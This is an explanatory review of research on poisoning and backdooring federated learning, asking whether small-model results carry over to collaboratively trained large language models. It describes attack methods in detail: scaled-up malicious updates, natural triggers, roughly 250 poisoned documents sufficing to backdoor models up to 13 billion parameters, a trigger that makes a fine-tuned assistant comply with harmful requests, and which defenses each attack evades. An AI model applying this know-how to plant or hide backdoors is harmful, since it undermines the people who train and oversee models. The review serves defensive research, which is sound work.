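# Whether federated poisoning results on small models hold at language-model scale

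## Federated learning, poisoning, and the small models on which they were studied

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which merges them and sends out the improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for data on phones, such as photos and typed text, which is good for training but often too private to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports later uses, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and the personalization of Apple's Siri. Groups that pool computers across the internet to train language models follow much the same pattern, but when they have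 no central server, clients are usually called nodes.

The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. Anyone who controls a client, or some of the text it trains on, can try to poison the shared model, which means pushing it in a direction they choose. Most experiments on poisoning in federated learning used models of at most about 120 million parameters. The language models that people now train together are hundreds of times larger, and it is unclear which of the findings hold at that size.

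### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the standard algorithm, proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends $w_t$ to each of them. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples of its own. Starting from $w_t$, it runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change and goes on to the next batch. With batches of $B$ examples and $E$ passes over its data, the client takes about $E n_k / B$ such steps. It ends up with parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, and its update is the difference $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the old model:

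$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_k$$

Clients with more data get larger weights in the average. *FedBlock* (2024), a paper on defending against backdoors with a blockchain, defines the weights so that they sum to one over the clients selected in each round. Ten selected clients with equal amounts of data would each get a weight of one tenth.

Averaging works better when the models start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit recognizers trained from different random starting points. When both recognizers started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either one alone. Because clients can take many steps between averages, the method also needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient after every step. However, the server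 receives only a single vector from each client, summarizing training steps that the server did not observe.

Poisoning studies often change the formula. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, whose setup many later papers copied, gave every update equal weight and added a server learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

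Here $N$ is the total number of clients, including those that don't take part in the round. If $m$ clients take part and $\eta = N/m$, the new model is the plain average of the local models. In their image experiment, $N$ was 100, $m$ was 10 and $\eta$ was 1, so the shared model moved only a tenth of the way to that average in each round. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed* that equal weights also have a security rationale, because under the original weighting a malicious client can gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

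### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the training examples. The client's software computes its update in the prescribed way, but from data that include the poisoned examples. If clients train on text that outsiders can write, the attacker may not need access to any client. The size of the attack has two measures, the poisoned count (the number of poisoned examples) and the poisoned share (their fraction of all training data). A fixed count becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows.

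In update poisoning, which most of the literature calls model poisoning, the attacker controls the whole vector that a client sends. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let their attacker control the local data, the learning rate and the number of training passes, alter the weights before submission, and change tactics from one round to the next. The attacker could not control the server's averaging rule or what other clients did.

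The second attacker is much stronger, largely because it can scale up its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that update poisoning with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. On a next-word predictor, update poisoning reached 50% success with 0.01% of the clients. To match this, data poisoning needed 400 of the 80,000 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results section. The gap is large by either figure, so a finding about one kind of attacker is weak evidence about the other.

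Attackers also differ in their aims. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be artificial, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of a tiny pattern of pixels in the corner of an image. It can also be a feature that occurs naturally, in which case nobody has to alter the input when the model is used. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general, and in its crudest versions the attacker sends random noise or an honest update with its sign reversed. A server can detect this damage by testing the model on ordinary inputs, but a well-made backdoor barely changes accuracy on those inputs.

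Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behavior, but they calculate it in different ways. For the green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted how often the model answered "bird" on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three images that the attacker had not trained on. Dao and colleagues averaged the rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. One attack they tested, IBA, optimizes its trigger against the current model. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was as high as 60% before any poisoning had begun, because the trigger fooled the clean model. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless it is compared with the rate for the same trigger on an unpoisoned model.

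Durability is how long a backdoor keeps working after the poisoning stops and clean training continues. Dao and colleagues measure it as the number of rounds the backdoor's success rate stays above 50%.

### Robust aggregation, norm clipping and adapters

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a corrupted minority. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients' updates. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbors. These rules require an honest majority, and their error bounds also depend on how much honest updates differ from one another. Most of them also require the server to see individual updates, which many federated systems prevent by using secure aggregation,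 a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result.

Norm clipping is simpler. The server picks a maximum length $M$ and replaces each update $\Delta_k$ with

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M\right)}$$

before averaging. An update shorter than $M$ passes through unchanged; a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length $M$. This caps what an attacker can gain by inflating an update, and does nothing about a small update that points the wrong way.

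Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) was developed for fine-tuning large models. The client freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. Clients send only $A$ and $B$, so an update to a model with billions of weights can have only a few million coordinates, fewer than the updates to some models in the older federated experiments.

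### The experimental base

Federated learning research used small models from the start. McMahan and colleagues first tried federated averaging on two networks, with 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters. Papers on attacks adopted similar tasks and moderately larger models. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a paper on making backdoors last, used the largest model among the studies below, a version of the GPT-2 language model with 120 million parameters.

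In the table, LeNet and ResNet are image classifiers, and an LSTM is a recurrent network that processes text one word at a time. GPT-2 and ALBERT are transformers, the architecture used in current language models.

| Study | Models and task | Parameters | Clients | Clients per round | Malicious share | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | ResNet-18, images | 2.7 million | 100 | 10 | one client in one round; varied in repeated attacks | 100 |
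| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | LSTM, next word | 10 million | 83,293 | 100 | one client in one round; varied in repeated attacks | 100 |
| Zhang, Panda and colleagues | LSTM, GPT-2, ResNet, LeNet; text and images | up to 120 million | 1,000 to 8,000 | 10 | about 0.2% to 1% of all updates | 500 to 2,200 |
| Dao and colleagues | ResNet-18, LeNet; images | under 20 million | 100 to 3,550 | 10 to 30 | 10% | 300 under attack, 300 after |
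| Dao and colleagues | LSTM, ALBERT; text | under 20 million | 83,293 and 660,120 | 100 and 50 | 10% | 200 under attack, 200 after |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | LeNet-5, ResNet-18; images | about 60,000 and 11 million (usual sizes) | 20 or 50 | all | 20% of 20 clients; 10% to 48% of 50 | 500 to 800 |

Models with the same name can differ in size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual parameters. The malicious share of clients also varies, from one in 83,293 to almost half. In the 50-client test of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, raising that share from 10% to 48% increased backdoor success by around 4% to 37%, depending on the attack.

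Dao and colleagues followed earlier papers in training their image model for 2,000 clean rounds, and their LSTM for 5,000, before introducing the attacker. The evidence is therefore weighted toward attacks on models that have already converged, so it applies better to a continually updated phone keyboard than to a language model partway through its first training run.

### What the benchmarks found

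Because the setups vary so much, two studies can disagree without either being wrong. Both benchmarks, BackFed and the one in *SoK*, were designed to run many attacks and defenses under common conditions, and both revealed incompatibilities in the earlier work.

Dao and colleagues reviewed the papers and the code and found that the experiments differed in how unevenly data was spread over clients, in the server's learning rate, in whether clients were weighted by dataset size, and in whether attackers struck in a single round, at fixed intervals, or continuously. In some papers all malicious clients trained on one shared dataset, which greatly affected durability but which few authors discussed. Dao and colleagues also found clear errors. Most attacks added the trigger to images after the software had normalized them, although a real attacker can only alter the image beforehand. The code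 for an attack named A3FL allowed pixel values that no image can have, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues fixed this. *Neurotoxin* trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

Reruns by Dao and colleagues overturned at least one published result. In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client plants only part of the trigger, and the original paper found this more effective than giving every attacker the whole pattern. Dao and colleagues found the reverse when clients were selected at random. The distributed version averaged 37.8% success on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for the whole pattern, and 0.2% against 65.2% on a handwriting dataset. In the original experiment, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, and when Dao and colleagues did the same, the distributed attack recovered some of its strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues rank the distributed backdoor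 among the strongest attacks, with an average success of 63% on CIFAR-10 across the defenses they tried, probably because every client in their simulation, including every attacker, takes part in every round.

The ranking of defenses depends just as much on the attack, so testing only one attack can lead to recommending the wrong defense for another. In CIFAR-10 experiments where all malicious clients sent scaled-up updates in a single round, the backdoor's success rate was 99.4% with plain averaging, 75.8% with Krum and zero with norm clipping. Krum did poorly because the scaled-up updates resembled one another and it selected one of them. When the attackers instead sent unscaled updates over 300 rounds, the success rate was 58.2% with plain averaging, 48.9% with norm clipping and 5.1% with Krum.

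Some robust rules seemed to do harm. Under the long attack, the backdoor succeeded 82.6% of the time with the trimmed mean, well above the rate with plain averaging, though it then lasted 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 for plain averaging. Dao and colleagues also show that a larger server learning rate produces the same pattern, making a model both pick up a backdoor faster and lose it faster, so a difference in the size of the server's steps, rather than the trimmed mean itself, may account for part of the gap.

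*SoK* covers 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defenses, two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of spreading the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed that several backdoor papers say they use federated averaging but actually use FedOpt, a close relative in which the server treats the averaged update as a gradient and applies its own learning rate. The two methods are identical when that rate is 1 and the weights are equal, so the mislabeling is fairly harmless. The larger divide is between methods with many local steps per round and FedSGD, in which each client takes a single step. Most attacks on update vectors were developed with FedSGD and most backdoors with many local steps, and each kind tends to do better in the setting where it was developed. The *Neurotoxin* backdoor averaged 15% success under FedSGD and 75% under FedOpt on handwritten digits spread evenly across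 clients. The tendency has exceptions, though. On CIFAR-10, the same attack averaged 27% under FedSGD and 17% under FedOpt.

Two reasonable experiments on text models can differ widely in how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on Reddit posts, with 10% of clients malicious and sending scaled-up updates, and the backdoor stayed above 95% success for all 200 rounds after the attack ended. The baseline attack in *Neurotoxin*, also against an LSTM trained on Reddit posts, fell below 50% success after 11 rounds. That attacker had one client in each round it joined, and the server clipped its updates. Backdoor durability therefore varies more than tenfold even at a fixed model size, so a comparison across sizes is informative only if it keeps the rest of the setup constant.

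### What changes at language-model scale

When the shared model is a large language model, the parameter count, the amount of clean data and the length of the run all change. By mid-2026, the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet had 100 billion parameters, in a two-day trial that Cruz describes in *Orion-100B*. The largest run open to unvetted participants by then had produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters.

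Covenant-72B resembles the systems in the table more closely than Orion-100B does. Each Covenant-72B node held a full copy of the model, as in federated averaging, whereas Orion-100B split the model so that each machine held only some of its layers, and Orion-100B admitted no untrusted participants. Covenant-72B has 600 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 in *Neurotoxin*. According to Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, it had about 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. That is far fewer participants than in federated training for a phone keyboard. One hostile node that took part throughout would supply around 5% of all updates, a larger share than any attacker in *Neurotoxin* had.

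The amount of clean data also varies. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images, and the Reddit corpus in BackFed contains about 20.5 million samples. Orion-100B trained on 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before its developers stopped the run to save money. They regarded it as a test of the system, well short of a complete training run. More clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned samples and gives honest clients more opportunity to overwrite what the poison taught the model.

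Length is the hardest of the three to compare because rounds can contain different amounts of training. One cycle of local training and merging in Orion-100B took about two hours, and Cruz reports 28 full cycles, fewer than the number of rounds in any row of the table. Tokens or optimizer steps are better units than rounds for comparing such a run with an experiment on phones.

The three do not always grow together. Pretraining from scratch raises all three, but fine-tuning a model of several billion parameters with LoRA adapters on a few thousand documents raises the parameter count and barely changes the other two. Even then, the updates stay short because they cover only the adapters.

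## Three views on whether the small-model results carry over

Researchers have reached three conclusions about poisoning at language-model scale. Some expect poisoning to get easier as models grow. Others think the published attacks exaggerate the danger to federated systems in real use. A third group thinks nobody can tell yet, because the experiments on large models and the experiments on federated learning studied different things. No single paper makes the full case for any of these views, and most of the papers that supply the premises are about narrower questions.

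### Poisoning gets easier with scale

The case for alarm has three premises:

1. Large models learn from fewer examples than small ones.
2. Large models have spare capacity, which can hold a backdoor without hurting ordinary performance.
3. Large models train on more data that nobody has vetted.

If all three are true, an attacker needs an ever smaller share of the training data and has ever more places to plant it.

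The first and third premises both appear in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper concludes that attacks become easier as models scale up, because a fixed number of documents is a smaller share of a larger dataset. The required share would also fall if the number of documents grew more slowly than the dataset.

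Other work on central training supports the first premise more directly. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* and found that larger models generally learned harmful behavior faster, except in one model family. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that their backdoor succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

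Spare capacity is the weakest of the three premises. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues mention it as a conjecture from earlier work in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), and they list the effect of model capacity as an open question. Their experiments weakly support it. In a small network of fixed size, a backdoor covering many people's handwriting was harder to plant than one covering a few, although they point out that honest clients with correctly labeled examples also helped to undo it.

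For the third premise, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. Federated fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, point out that honest clients often train on third-party or crowd-sourced text, and planting poison in it can cost $100 or less.

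Souly, Bowen, Hu and their colleagues all trained their models centrally and make no claims about federated learning. Extending their conclusion to federated learning requires a fourth premise, that poisoned examples held by a few clients affect the merged model about as much as they would if all the data were pooled. People who think the federated attacks are overblown reject this premise.

### The published attacks overstate the danger

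*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for reassurance. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which makes Gboard. The paper argues that attackers in real systems control very few clients, that the server rarely selects those clients, and that defenses that take little computation can handle them when they are selected.

They begin with the attacker's budget. Leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and papers on defenses went up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker could rent a botnet, hijack a popular app, or buy phones and break into them, which at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would then have to evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Anyone with that much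 access could use it for bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's maker might control that many phones, but would probably control the server as well, in which case no defense run by the server would help.

The table compares the settings in earlier studies of untargeted poisoning with the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

| Setting | Earlier studies | Practical range |
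|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organizations |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction of the devices, or all the organizations |
| Malicious share of clients | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% for data poisoning, 0.01% for update poisoning |
| Poisoned examples per malicious client | about as many as an honest client's examples | up to 100 times as many |

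The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker doesn't have to break into the device. Even the lower limit allows 100,000 phones running Gboard, which would cost about $2.5 million to buy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training on three datasets to test what attackers could do within these limits. They used existing attacks and stronger ones of their own, which mislabel large amounts of data or push the model directly toward higher error. The last three columns give the model's accuracy under plain averaging, according to the paper's introduction.

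| Task | Model | Clients (per round) | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, handwritten characters | LeNet | 34,000 (50) | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, images | VGG9, an image classifier | 1,000 (25) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase, shopping records | one hidden layer, about 0.7 million parameters | 5,000 (25) | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

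These losses are modest compared with earlier claims that a single malicious client can keep plain averaging from converging. But the paper gives inconsistent figures for them. The results section reports a loss on FEMNIST of about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 from update poisoning, while the introduction gives 2 for data poisoning and 10 for update poisoning.

Three simple defenses removed most of the remaining damage: norm clipping, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum's selection several times and averages the updates it picks. Within the practical ranges, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any dataset, and at 1% malicious clients the loss was still below 1 point in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with update poisoning by 0.1% of clients, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum fully withstood the attack, while accuracy under norm clipping fell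 by less than 5 points. Norm clipping needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, whose computation grows with the square of the number of updates, which matters when a server merges thousands per round. Capping how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

Most of the protection under plain averaging comes from random selection. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a malicious client about once every 200 rounds, or two or three times in the FEMNIST run. But Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a single malicious update of unlimited size stops all further learning. Their measure may understate this damage because it compares the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack, so a model that learned well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still get a good score.

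Random selection protects much less when there are few participants and all of them contribute to every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this arrangement with 50 organizations, such as banks or hospitals, and found that data poisoning had a negligible effect even under plain averaging. They did not test update poisoning in this setting, arguing that contracts and professionally maintained software make it unlikely. Covenant-72B had a similar structure but was open to strangers. One hostile node would make up about 5% of its participants, which is 500 times the ceiling for update poisoning, so the reassuring figures for phones don't apply to such a run.

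The study also tested only untargeted poisoning, on small models that classify images or shopping records. According to an appendix, a backdoor attack based on simple mislabeling can get past state-of-the-art defenses, even though the same method does not lower general accuracy. The study's reassuring results need as much scrutiny as the alarming results reported elsewhere, because they also come from small models and concern a different attack from the one that worries people most about language models.

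The argument about backdoors relies on a different study, in which Sun and colleagues trained a small digit recognizer on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, while an attacker tried to make it read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Norm clipping, which limits the size of each client's update, stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it.

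In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients, random client selection, unreliable devices and no scaled-up updates. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four among ten chosen. Attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions became erratic, especially on tabular data, but several still did well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. They conclude that backdoors remain a real threat.

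The last premise is that honest training dilutes poison. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) builds a defense on this effect. But in its small image experiment, dilution alone left the backdoor almost fully effective when half the trainers were malicious. Dilution needs a large honest majority, so this premise depends on the claim that attackers are few.

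Some attack designers accept the criticism but say their attacks can succeed anyway. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor that survives tight norm clipping even when the attacker rarely takes part, although Krum and the median can counter it. In *BadSampler* (2024), Liu, Wang and Yuan agree that earlier attacks assumed too many malicious clients. Their attacker only chooses which of a client's clean examples to train on, and still lowered accuracy by up to 8.98% under FLTrust, a robust aggregation rule that weights updates by trust scores. But they treat up to 10% malicious clients as practical, a hundred times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* is the stronger reply because its attack doesn't need many attackers, and it suggests that norm clipping alone is not enough reason to dismiss backdoors.

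### The evidence does not carry across

Someone who doubts both arguments can point out that the experiments differ in more than model size. Most experiments on large models add poisoned documents to centralized training, while most federated experiments have malicious clients send harmful updates to small models. The two setups therefore also differ in what the attacker controls and whether updates are averaged. So we can't tell what would happen in a large federated run from either the alarming results on large models or the reassuring results on small ones.

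This view also draws on several sources. Zhao and colleagues observe that research on federated backdoors has focused on a minority of malicious clients and assumed that honest clients' data is clean. *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on a defense for federated fine-tuning, calls the effect of backdoor attacks in that setting "underexplored". Neither paper claims that results from small models are uninformative. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues say that many published conclusions fail to transfer from the laboratory to deployment, but they don't compare models of different sizes.

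The mismatch matters because a defense against one kind of attacker can be useless against another. Norm clipping doesn't stop an honest client from unknowingly training on poisoned text, and it doesn't limit the resulting update if the update has an ordinary length. Krum needs a majority of clean clients, and widely spread poison can remove that majority even if no client is malicious. Zhao and colleagues found that, on models with 7 billion parameters, Krum worked while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data and failed beyond that.

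Their experiment is also an exception to the claim that federated evidence comes from small models. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise studies language models trained by many participants. The gap in evidence is closing, but it is widest for pretraining, because these newer experiments fine-tune existing models. Scale may still matter where direct evidence is lacking, so some of the steps from one setting to the other need their own tests.

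### Four points of disagreement

The views differ first on how to measure the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues use an absolute count, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use the share of clients an attacker controls. For an app with a billion users, 0.1% of clients is a million phones, and 50 poisoned examples on each would give the attacker 50 million. If the count determines whether a backdoor succeeds, a low ceiling on the share of compromised clients is little evidence that phone-based systems are safe.

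That comparison assumes that an example on one client's phone counts for as much as an example in a central dataset. Whether it does depends on averaging. In the reassuring account, the updates of many honest clients outweigh those of a few attackers. Zhao and colleagues argue that when poisoned data is spread over many honest clients, their updates all shift the model in the same direction, and the backdoor accumulates as the server averages them.

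Durability matters because attackers on phones rarely get to participate in training. A malicious client selected once every 200 rounds needs a backdoor that lasts about that long, or it has to start over each time. Rare participation protects large models less if they keep backdoors longer, but the case for reassurance gets stronger with scale if a long run supplies enough clean training to erase the backdoor before the client is selected again.

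The remaining dispute is about dimension, the number of coordinates in an update. An update with billions of coordinates may give an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees of most robust rules depend on dimension. But adapters have far fewer coordinates than the models they modify, and honest updates may vary mainly along a few directions, in which case the attacker's advantage would be smaller than the parameter count suggests.

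## Does a fixed number of poisoned samples suffice as models and datasets grow?

Research on poisoning language models used to measure the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and simple attacks survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, those shares come to 260 million and 2.6 million tokens. Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether attackers have to plant more text as datasets grow, and the case that poisoning gets easier with scale depends heavily on their result.

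### Seventy-two pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran each setup with three random seeds, for 72 runs in all.

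The backdoor, which they took from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A poisoned document begins as ordinary text and turns into random tokens after the trigger. To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. The perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

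$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Predictable prose has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text and counted as a successful attack. The measure captures how garbled the output is on average, so it is not a success rate in the usual sense.

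With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by a dataset's size in tokens gives the poisoned share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
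| 600 million | 12 billion (standard ratio) | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion (standard ratio) | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion (standard ratio) | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion (standard ratio) | 0.00016% |

The share fell 43-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and 250 documents were enough throughout.

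"Near-constant" still leaves room for some growth, though. Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so their results show only that the minimum for each model size lies between 100 and 250 documents. It could have grown up to 2.5-fold while models and datasets grew 22-fold. If the minimum followed a power law, that growth would imply an exponent of about 0.3, and extrapolating to 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant-72B, would raise the requirement from 250 documents to about 420. Even in this case, the worst for the attacker, the required share of the training data would fall steeply. The training curves suggest that the true growth is smaller, because with 500 poisoned documents in the training data, models of all sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of them.

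A more serious worry is that model size and data size grew together in the main runs, so two opposite effects could have canceled. More clean data might dilute the poison while a larger model learns more from each poisoned document. The extra runs with the smaller models partly address this, because a fourfold change in clean data at a fixed model size made little difference. If dilution has so little effect, model size can't have a large opposite effect, at least for this backdoor. But Souly and colleagues trained the two larger models on only one amount of data each, so this check doesn't cover models above 2 billion parameters.

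### Why densely packed poison is less efficient

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training, to test more variations. They resumed training from the halfway point with a different backdoor, one that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They measured the attack success rate as the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched.

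They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. In a separate test, they took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into the original run and trained them only on poisoned samples, using the same learning rate (the size of each training step). The attack reached a high success rate on each checkpoint after about four batches.

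The density of poison within poisoned batches did affect how many poisoned samples the attack needed, with more needed at 50% than at 10%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. This is plausible because all the examples in a batch contribute to a single step. Ten similar poisoned examples in one batch contribute nearly the same direction to one step, whereas spreading them over ten batches gives ten steps, each computed after the model has been updated by the previous one.

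The test with fully poisoned batches partly fits this account. Each Pythia batch contained 1,024 sequences, so four batches used about 4,000 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents that sufficed when scattered through pretraining. However, four steps were enough to plant the backdoor, so the number of steps can't be all that matters either. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different backdoors and training stages.

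Souly and colleagues expect density to matter little in realistic attacks, because an attacker's text would be spread thinly over a huge dataset. That expectation is reasonable for web-scraped documents, but less so for a federated client whose small dataset is mostly poison.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Each dataset contained poisoned examples, in which the model complied with a harmful request that included the trigger, and an equal number of examples in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. The rest was harmless instruction data. The success rate was the share of harmful requests with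 the trigger that the model complied with, as judged by another language model.

Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. An automated search for a simple formula that fits the results gave

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-\left(0.86^{\beta}\right)}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poisoned count. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the required count grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the tested range. The formula they found for Pythia doesn't contain $n$ at all.

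GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A backdoor that switched answers to German exceeded an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. The reason is unknown because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

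The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-Turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The required number is therefore fixed only for a given training recipe, and 250 is not a general threshold.

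The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when scattered through the dataset. Poison saved for the end worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed if the learning rate had decayed to almost zero by then. Twenty poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not after the model had trained on clean data. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

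### What later clean training does to the backdoor

When poisoned samples are scattered throughout the training data, the model keeps seeing them until training ends. To test what happens afterward, Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate declined slowly, and how slowly depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single decay rate can't describe how durable a backdoor is. With only three arrangements to compare, they drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

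In another run, they gave a nearly finished Pythia model five batches containing only poisoned samples, then clean data for the rest of its schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

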